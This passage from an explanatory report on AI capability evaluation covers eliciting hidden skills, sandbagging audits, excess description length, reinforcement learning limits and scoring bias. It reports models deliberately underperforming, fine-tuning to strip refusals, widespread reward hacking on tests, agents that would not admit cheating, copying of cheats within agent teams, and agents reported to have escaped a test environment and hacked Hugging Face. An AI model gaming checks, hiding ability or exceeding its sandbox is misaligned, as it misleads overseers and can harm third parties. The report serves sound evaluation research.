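One objection is that if a little fine-tuning hid a skill, a little more is bound to recover it. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data as for models locked afterwards. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the researchers had deliberately trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may have made it easier to elicit than a skill that nobody has ever drawn out.

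### Models built to resist elicitation

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, made the test harder by using models locked with a method based on circuit-breaking, as well as ordinary password-locked ones. Circuit-breaking is a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce certain outputs. The paper compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs.

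On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough to bring out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, and steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help. An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would therefore have trusted it too much. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

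AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a later test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had one team build five models, two of which underperformed unless a password was present, and asked another team to work out which ones. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of both. The testers ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. Training on demonstrations of other tasks was unreliable. Training the models to stop refusing requests restored none of the lost performance and lowered most of their scores.

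The gains from training may not measure how much skill was hidden. On a set of security challenges, giving one model the password raised its score by 13 percentage points, while training it on a single demonstration raised the score by about 35. Some models that weren't hiding any ability also improved, in one case by 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. On noughts and crosses, training took most models to nearly 100%, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The testers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which tends to inflate the gain a little.

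### Telling eliciting from teaching

The noughts and crosses result is plainly a case of teaching, and of poor teaching. Most cases are less clear. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4, which raised its success on METR's tasks from 5% to 30%, could have brought out existing skill, added new skill or done both. The difference matters for risk because almost anyone with the weights can unlock a skill that needs only one example, but fewer people can produce one that needs a large set of expert data.

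Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model takes from the training data. They start from the model's loss on an example, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 is a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/16 is a loss of 4 bits. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it for the first time, and let *L* be the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. For *n* training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

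EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* · *L*.

The sum in brackets is the total surprise in the training data, measured when the model first sees each example. The last term is the surprise that would remain on *n* new examples after training. The difference, EDL, measures how much the model learned that helps it predict unseen answers. If the answers are random, there is nothing general to learn, so the two terms are equal on average and EDL is about zero no matter how long training runs.

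Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 4 bits and end at 1 bit. The first already has the skill, and one example is enough to bring its loss down to 1. The second lacks the skill, and the task combines four things that are new to it. Each example shows one of them, and the loss stays at 4 until the examples have covered all four.

| Training examples | Skill present: EDL | Skill present: EDL per example | Skill absent: EDL | Skill absent: EDL per example |
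|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 3.0 | 0 bits | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1.5 | 0 bits | 0.0 |
| 4 | 3 bits | 0.75 | 12 bits | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.375 | 12 bits | 1.5 |

For instance, with two examples and the skill present, the losses are 4 and 1, for a total of 5 bits. The finished model would need 2 bits for two new examples, so EDL is 3 bits.

Donoway and colleagues predict curves with these shapes, though real curves are smoother. When training elicits a skill, EDL per example falls from the start, because later examples add little. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example can rise first, because each example makes the others more useful until the model has trained on every part of the task. Teaching also takes more total information to reach the same final performance (12 bits against 3 in this case).

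One of their toy models explains why a single example can have such a large effect. A learner is choosing among *m* equally likely rules and sees an example that only one of them fits. Its uncertainty drops from log₂ *m* bits (4 bits for 16 rules) to zero. Similarly, a model that can already do the arithmetic could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which kind of reply the evaluator wants.

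On average, a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit about the rule, because the average information in a label can't exceed the label's entropy. A surprising label can give more. If only one of the 16 rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies that rule and gives 4 bits. Donoway and colleagues are right that a label can give more than one bit, but wrong to extend the claim to the average. The limit on average information may help explain the MMLU result, since a four-option answer gives at most 2 bits on average, whereas a complete program can give hundreds.

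The experimental evidence so far fits the theory. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to real models, finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, often only a few bits from one example. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment in which teaching a model multiplication first turned a later task from a teaching case into an eliciting case and cut the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

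*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a related paper from 2025, counts trained weights instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, out of the billions such models typically have, closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Such a small number of weights can hardly store a new skill, but training them can change which existing skills the model uses.

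EDL depends on the training method, so evaluators can use it to compare two models only if both were trained with the same method. Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning. The required layout of an answer can also make EDL misleading. A model learns the layout within a few examples, so EDL per example falls at first even if the model has yet to learn the skill itself. Scoring only the answer, and not the words around it, reduces this problem.

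Any definition of true capability has to specify how much of the answer the set-up may supply, and EDL offers a way to measure that amount in bits. An evaluator could report that a model scores 70% after absorbing 5 bits from the training data and 85% after absorbing 5,000 bits, and readers could decide which score describes the original model.

### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce

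Reinforcement learning gives a model scores but no answers, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it elicitation by definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two effects. Training improves efficiency if the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. It expands capability if the model can now solve a problem that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

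The second definition is too strict to test, because no finite number of failures shows that a success rate is zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore asks whether complete solutions appear within a practical number of attempts.

Published results are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points with one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. This suggests that the training makes the model favour its usual answers even more and produce less varied ones. The drop alone is weak evidence, because the percentages match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem. Still, it is a reason for evaluators to keep testing the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, especially if an attacker could make many attempts.

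*KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for and combine information, and reports the opposite. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen, which *KARL* presents as evidence that training went beyond what the original model knew. However, the original model could fail a problem sixteen times in a row and still have a success rate of up to 17% per attempt (at 95% confidence), so it may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

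*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the name of a method doesn't determine whether it elicits existing capability or creates new capability. Rewards alone mostly make rare successes common, but combining them with search, interaction or new information can lead the model to solutions it would not otherwise have reached.

In practice, reinforcement learning can't start without some successes. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds 10% of the time, at least one attempt will succeed on about 81% of problems. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, that falls to 1.6%. On nearly all the problems, every attempt then scores zero, so training has no better attempts to reinforce.

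Qu found that this can happen even when the model has mastered every part of the task. In experiments on made-up tasks with three small models, some versions could carry out each step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and did not improve. After a modest number of demonstrations of how to combine the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect on reasoning problems. When a teacher gave a little guidance on selected problems near the limit of what the model could solve, the success rate with 256 attempts rose more consistently than under ordinary reinforcement learning.

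A flat curve during reinforcement learning therefore does not show that the model lacks the skill. Qu proposes that, before training, evaluators give the model many attempts at the whole task and also test each step separately. If the model can do the steps but not the whole task, a few demonstrations may be enough. If it fails the steps, either it needs to be taught them or the evaluator has divided the task wrongly.

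### Other reasons why training falls short

Good demonstrations can take a lot of expert time to produce. A multiple-choice answer takes seconds to write down, but demonstrating a cyberattack might take an expert 20 hours or more. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that developers may be able to produce only a handful of demonstrations, which may be too few for training to work. The password-locked results are encouraging, but those tasks were short and the hidden skill was probably easy to find.

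Some skills may be too hard for any human to demonstrate. Redwood Research thinks people can compensate for a while with extra effort, for instance by spending a week on an action that takes a model five minutes. That stops working once the model is far enough ahead. Greenblatt and colleagues gave the same warning in 2024, and it already applies in mathematics, where models have since solved open problems. Reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But if the judges can't tell good answers from bad ones, the model may learn to exploit their mistakes.

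Models may also do best with methods that people don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to imitate those experts would check less often and could do worse, even if every demonstration were correct. Before fine-tuning on human work, evaluators can study the model's successful attempts, if there are any, and use the best ones as demonstrations.

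Fine-tuning may also miss skills that a model acquires during a long task, when it can learn from its notes, its errors and the files it reads without any change to its weights. Redwood Research imagines a model that practised learning over days during training and turns out to be able to learn over a month. Developers may have no effective way to train on tasks that long, so they couldn't use training to elicit that ability or check that they had fully elicited it. Tillman's compute extrapolation is a related idea. If a model keeps improving at lengths far beyond those in its training, evaluators would learn little about how far it could get by fine-tuning it on short demonstrations, and would need long test runs to find out.

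Models might also underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning is a promising remedy because it can restore performance even when nobody knows why the model did badly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated task as a short-term precaution. They, Greenblatt and colleagues, and Redwood Research all caution that the evidence comes from models that researchers built to underperform, and that models that underperform for other reasons could respond differently. Better scores after training also don't prove that a model was underperforming deliberately, since ordinary models often improve too.

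### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model by reinforcement learning.

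Training the model to stop refusing brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero, with little or no loss of general ability. Its scores then rose substantially on many biology tests. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a stronger model at the time, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, it matched o3 on average.

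In cybersecurity, scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts added at most four points each. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped more in biology than in cybersecurity because the model faced specific, removable obstacles in biology. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts. It mostly failed those tasks for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and it had already had extensive training in that kind of work.

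Several methods each added at most four points, which looks like a plateau, and OpenAI treated the results as one reason to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's capability, because their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple. They also didn't fine-tune any of the competing open models, so their comparison understates what an attacker could get from those models.

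The results come from a mid-2025 model and are weak evidence about its successors. The method is also unsettled. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed as unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model could do in the worst case after realistic tampering. It also cites a finding consistent with the difference between eliciting a skill and teaching one. When developers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data, the model became more than ten times as resistant to learning the related skills through fine-tuning as it was with protections added after training. An attacker then has to teach the model those skills, which takes more than a few demonstrations.

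## When is an estimate too high?

A capability score can overstate what a model can do, although evaluators often call it a lower bound, as OpenAI does with any single round of elicitation. They reason that a model can't succeed at something it is unable to do, so more effort can only reveal more ability. That holds for one genuine success, but a score averages marks over many attempts, and some marks may go to answers the model remembered or looked up, or to wrong answers the grader accepted. Evaluators can also raise a score themselves, for instance by trying ten scaffolds and reporting the best result.

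### Memorised answers

A model that saw a task's solution in training may repeat it without being able to solve a similar new task. METR advises keeping solutions out of the training data and looking for specific evidence of memorisation before discarding a high score. For example, the model might quote long passages of a published solution, write a finished program on the first try when the task normally takes repeated debugging, or score highly even though its reasoning shows that it misunderstood the problem. An unusually high score is not enough evidence by itself, because the model may be good at that task. If memorisation clearly raised the score, evaluators should drop the task and reweight the others.

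As a broader check, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons in March without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public optimisation problems. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how far a few tasks can move the estimate. Memorisation could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on other optimisation problems.

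Excluding the public tasks also removed much of one kind of work, so the comparison could not distinguish memory from skill. Comparing old tasks with new ones of the same kind and difficulty is better. OpenAI did roughly this when it tested Astra on recently disclosed flaws.

### Cheating on the task

Models can also get credit for a task without doing it, for example by altering the program that checks the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then decide whether to rescore the suspicious runs.

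The choice of mark can matter a lot. The table compares 50% time horizons for three OpenAI models. The first row comes from METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The GPT-5.4 figures are second-hand, from the news site gentic.news. The last row comes from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), which describes a June evaluation by METR.

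| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | about 5.7 hours | about 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours |

The last figure is far outside the range that METR considers reliable. In March its longest task took a person less than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation. METR's formula shows how this can happen. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *t*, its 50% horizon is

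*h* = *t* · (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply a β of about 0.8. With that value, a model that completes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 12 hours. If cheating raises its success rate to 85%, the horizon becomes about 140 hours. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, so the real calculation is less simple, but near the top of the test a moderate number of false successes can multiply the estimate. The widening gap in the table therefore doesn't show by itself that newer models cheat more.

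Cheating rates differ widely between models. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

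If a model cheats in 0.8% of its runs on a test, counting those runs as failures can lower its success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. If it cheats in 62.8% of them, most of its score could be false. But these rates don't carry over directly to other tests, and some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating wouldn't raise a capability score. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that made room in a shared file store by deleting something another team was still using.

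### What a cheating run hides

Marking every cheating run as a failure can make an estimate too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on this in *Every Model Cheats* by giving 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems in which the aim is to recover a secret string. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions.

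With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, partly because they looked for fewer kinds of it. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of those passes showed no sign of cheating, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold.

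They then repeated the test with a plain instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, and again with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The table shows how many of the 23 tasks each model passed, for four of the most affected models.

| Model | No instruction, all passes | No instruction, clean | Plain instruction, clean | Warning, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
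| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks when it cheated a lot and 20 when it didn't cheat, so its first score was about right as an estimate of what it could do, even though more than half of the passes behind that score weren't valid evidence. Calling GPT-5.4's score "inflated fivefold" is similarly misleading, because the model solved nine tasks without cheating once it had the plain instruction.

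Across all the models, the clean rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the plain instruction (excluding one model whose run was invalid) and to 34.4% with the warning. If the true rate is close to 36%, counting cheats as successes overestimates it by about 5 points, and counting them as failures underestimates it by about 10. Each model had only one attempt per task under each instruction, so the individual rows are noisy. Even the clean rate may be too high, because the contests took place between 2022 and 2024, so the models may have remembered solutions, and the audit checked only what the models did.

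The better remedy is therefore to rerun the task with clear rules and, where possible, with the shortcut blocked. Even after the warning, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and they shifted from searching the web towards looking for answers in the test's own files.

Evaluators also have to detect cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues' automated judge tended to miss it in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added pattern searches and human review. Asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for these checks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it.

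Cheating can also be evidence of a different ability. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. We would learn little from stolen answers about whether the agents could do the test's tasks, but breaking into a real company is serious evidence of hacking skill.

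Putting agents into teams can make the problem worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An evaluator who finds one cheat in a team's shared record should therefore suspect the later work too, and may have to start again with a clean record.

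### Faulty graders

Graders can also pass bad work when the model has made an honest attempt. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes code by AI agents that often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. The tests checked whether the code worked in particular cases, while the reviewers also considered whether it was usable. A score from those tests may accurately measure an agent's ability to pass tests but greatly overestimate its ability to do a programmer's job.

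Small grading errors matter more when a model has many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, independently each time. On a task the model cannot do at all, the chance of at least one false success is 5% with one attempt, about 40% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. An evaluator could easily mistake this rise for successful elicitation.

Faulty graders and task descriptions also cause models to fail tasks they should pass, and correcting only those errors biases the estimate upward. METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it examined only failures. Reviewing the successes might have revealed tasks that were too easy to pass. When METR (2026) revised its whole test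 suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, easy reward hacks or scoring errors.

### Help that belongs to the evaluator

Even when a model succeeds without cheating and the grader is sound, the estimate can overstate what a user would get if the evaluator supplied help that the user won't have. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs, for example, the model received feedback on each answer. Hints in a scaffold or skills taught by fine-tuning can have the same effect.

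METR advises that evaluators may give a model facts that would be useful on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, but that a failure still counts if the model fails because it lacks a hint that matters only to one task.

Evaluators can also put a weaker model into the same scaffold. If it does almost as well as the stronger model, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the stronger model's score. Naptime passes this check on the buffer overflow tasks, where GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse than GPT-4 Turbo. The check isn't conclusive, because a scaffold might contain a hint that only the stronger model can use.

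### Picking the best of ten scaffolds

A score can be too high even when every run is honest, simply because the evaluator chose the highest. Suppose ten scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries all of them on 100 tasks. If every result is like an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of one scaffold's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scaffold should score about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%. It is no better than the others and has only had the most luck.

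In practice the scaffolds attempt the same tasks, which usually makes this bias smaller. If every scaffold solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and the test happens to contain 55 easy tasks, all ten scaffolds score 55%. The test is a little too easy, but choosing the "best" scaffold doesn't add to the error, because luck in the choice of tasks raises or lowers all the scores together.

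Real results are somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all ten scaffolds shared that pattern, and each mixed task had a 50% chance of success, their scores could differ only on about 33 tasks. Luck would then give each scaffold's score a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and the best of the ten scores would average 54.4%.

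| Scaffolds tried | Expected best score, independent results | Expected best score, a third of tasks uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 56.5% |

The bias shrinks less if the scaffolds are good at different tasks, since their scores then have less luck in common.

A fresh test set removes the bias. The evaluator picks the winner on the first 100 tasks, runs only that scaffold on 100 new ones and reports the second score, which will average 50% because the new tasks played no part in the choice. Running the winner again on the old tasks requires no new tasks, but it removes only the luck in the runs, not any advantage the scaffold has on those particular tasks.

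Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task inflates the estimate much more. If ten scaffolds each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time. METR similarly built a "composite" agent that matched the best result of any agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR used the composite to find out how long a horizon its tasks could measure. It warned that the figure was biased upward, and did not think anyone could build an agent nearly that good with one attempt per task.

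### Tuning on the test tasks

Evaluators usually refine a scaffold by reading the failures, changing the prompt and trying again, rather than choosing among finished scaffolds. After enough rounds, the scaffold may fit the quirks of those tasks more than the ability they are meant to measure. METR guards against this by choosing and adjusting its scaffold on a small development set, then measuring performance on a larger, separate test set.

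METR also advises evaluators to compare the development and test scores. A much higher development score suggests overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the test set. METR then recommends trying a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, because the extra tuning may have made the agent worse at other tasks, which would make the test score too low.

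This comparison is unreliable when the task sets are small. Suppose an agent scores 70% on development tasks and 50% on test tasks. With 100 tasks in each set, the 20-point gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 tasks in each, the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With sets of either size, the gap may also arise because the development tasks are easier.

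A separate test set doesn't help if the model's developer has tuned for it. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's estimates relied on few long tasks and that a public paper describes each one. A developer could train on similar problems, such as cybersecurity contests, and lengthen its model's measured time horizon without improving the model as much on other tasks. The post doesn't show that any developer has done this. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

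### When "lower bound" is justified

Evaluators can fairly call a score a lower bound if they subtract a margin of error, the grader accepts only real successes, the tasks are new to both the model and the people who tuned the set-up, and the model gets no help that its eventual users would lack. If a model solves 60 of 100 fresh tasks, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 51%. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so 75 minutes was a defensible lower bound but the estimate itself was not.

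Such intervals cover only some of the possible errors. METR's horizons also depend on rough estimates of how long people need for each task. METR thinks the estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. By one estimate, correcting this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

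A test score is also a lower bound only for tasks similar to those in the test. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The same score can therefore be a lower bound on what a model could do on similar tasks with better elicitation, but overestimate how well it would work in an ordinary office.

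A claim that a model can do something at least once needs much less evidence. One success is enough if a person confirms that the model's attack works on real, up-to-date software and that nobody gave the model the crucial step. But a single success picked from thousands of attempts is very little evidence of how often the model could do it again.

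## How can an evaluator tell that an estimate has stopped rising?

A run of flat scores shows that the latest methods have stopped helping, but it puts no limit on what an untried method would achieve. The table gives the best score so far after each round of elicitation for two invented models, A and B, tested on the same 100 tasks.

| Round | What the evaluators add | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
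| 1 | a short prompt | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | worked examples | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | a command line | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | a second scaffold | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | ten times the token budget | 41% | 41% |
| 6 | fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations | 41% | 76% |

After round five, any rule based only on the scores must give the same result for both models. If that result is a plateau, it is badly wrong for B. Requiring more flat rounds would only move the problem to a later round, so every test for a plateau needs some assumption about untried methods.

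One simple assumption is that methods come up in random order, so that the best one is as likely to come last as first. If a team has tried *n* methods and other people go on to try *m* more, the chance that one of the new methods beats all the old ones is

*m* / (*n* + *m*),

provided no two methods are equally good. After five methods, the sixth has a 1 in 6 chance of setting a new record. The length of the flat run makes no difference to this figure, which is the same whether the last record came in round three or round five. A team that has tried 20 methods and expects outsiders to try 200 should put the chance of someone beating its best at 91%.

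In real searches, evaluators tend to start with the methods they expect to work, which makes later records less likely than the formula implies. But people keep inventing techniques that were not available to the first team, which makes later records more likely. The formula also doesn't predict the size of the improvement, and a gain of half a point would matter much less than model B's gain of 35 points.

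### Recovering a skill that is known to be there

Evaluators can test their elicitation on a model whose ability they already know. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a familiar reference model to see whether the score is reasonable, and trying it on a password-locked model.

Suppose a locked model scores 20% without its password and 70% with it. A team that reaches 68% without the password has recovered 48 of the 50 hidden points. If a team instead levels off at 30%, it has recovered only 10, so a flat curve from that team on a new model would be very weak evidence that the model can't score higher.

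Success is harder to interpret than failure, because it supports the team's estimate for a new model only if any skill hidden in that model is about as easy to bring out as the one in the practice model. Redwood Research recommends repeating the exercise with several kinds of hidden skill and several differences between the test and real use. It thinks a few varied successes would be substantial evidence, because there are also theoretical reasons to expect fine-tuning to work whatever causes the poor performance.

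Even in a varied exercise, researchers can check whether a skill has been recovered only if they have already seen the model use it. The exercise therefore doesn't help with an ability that nobody has ever elicited, the case that worries evaluators most.

### The slope at the largest budget

When the effort is compute, evaluators can check whether the curve was still rising at the point where the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope there as

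slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2),

where the cap is the largest token budget tested. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the score is still rising. Their threshold of 1 point for a model that is still improving corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling.

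On SWE-Bench Pro, one successful attempt can decide whether a model counts as levelled off or still improving. Each model made 500 attempts with feedback and 500 without. If one attempt out of 500 succeeds during the last doubling, the slope is 0.7 and the model counts as levelled off, but if two succeed, the slope is 1.3 and it counts as still improving. This may be why the results there showed no clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 counted as still improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

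A measured slope of zero is also compatible with a real gain. If none of 500 attempts succeeds during the last doubling of effort, the true gain over that doubling could still be as high as 0.6 points at the 95% confidence level, treating the attempts as independent. That gain is equivalent to a slope of 2 points per tenfold increase in effort. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 attempts per model under each feedback condition, a flat end to the curve would be compatible with a slope of up to 17 points per tenfold increase. An evaluator who wants to show that a curve has levelled off should report both the measured slope and the highest slope consistent with the data.

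The slope describes only the last doubling, so an evaluator who uses it to rule out later gains is assuming that a flat curve will stay flat. This assumption can fail if the benchmark has gaps in its range of task lengths. AISI roughly estimates that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. On a benchmark with only those two lengths, the curve would rise at budgets of millions of tokens, stay flat for perhaps a hundredfold increase in budget, and then rise again. Its slope at 100 million tokens would be zero. Including tasks of many lengths makes such gaps less likely.

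AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", meaning budgets large enough for a score to be worth interpreting. It looks for the point where extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. This could reveal growth that barely shows in the average score. If a model already solves most of a benchmark's easy tasks, a few new successes on the hardest ones raise its average only slightly, although they may matter most for risk.

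### False plateaus

Scores can also level off because of how the test is set up, most simply because it limits the number of turns. Suppose an evaluator raises the token budget from 10 million to 50 million but keeps a limit of 250 turns. At about 64,000 tokens per turn, every attempt ends by 16 million tokens, so the curve is flat beyond that point regardless of what the model could have done. Time limits have the same effect. Evaluators can detect both by recording how each failed attempt ended. If many failures ended at a limit, the plateau is weak evidence of what the model can do.

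Poor memory handling is harder to spot because the attempts use their full budget. The scaffold deletes or badly summarises what the model learned earlier, so the model spends the extra tokens relearning it. If transcripts show the model reopening the same files or repeating commands that have already failed, poor memory handling may be the cause. Evaluators can test for this by changing only how the scaffold stores its record of the attempt, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3.

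Running a second model in the same scaffold can also help locate the cause. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three coding scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own typical failures. In Goose, most were reasoning failures. In OpenHands-SDK, agents often failed at checking their work or reached the turn limit, and in OpenCode they got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. The same patterns appeared with both models, which suggests that the scaffolds caused them. A model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A token budget that is generous in one scaffold can therefore be tight in another.

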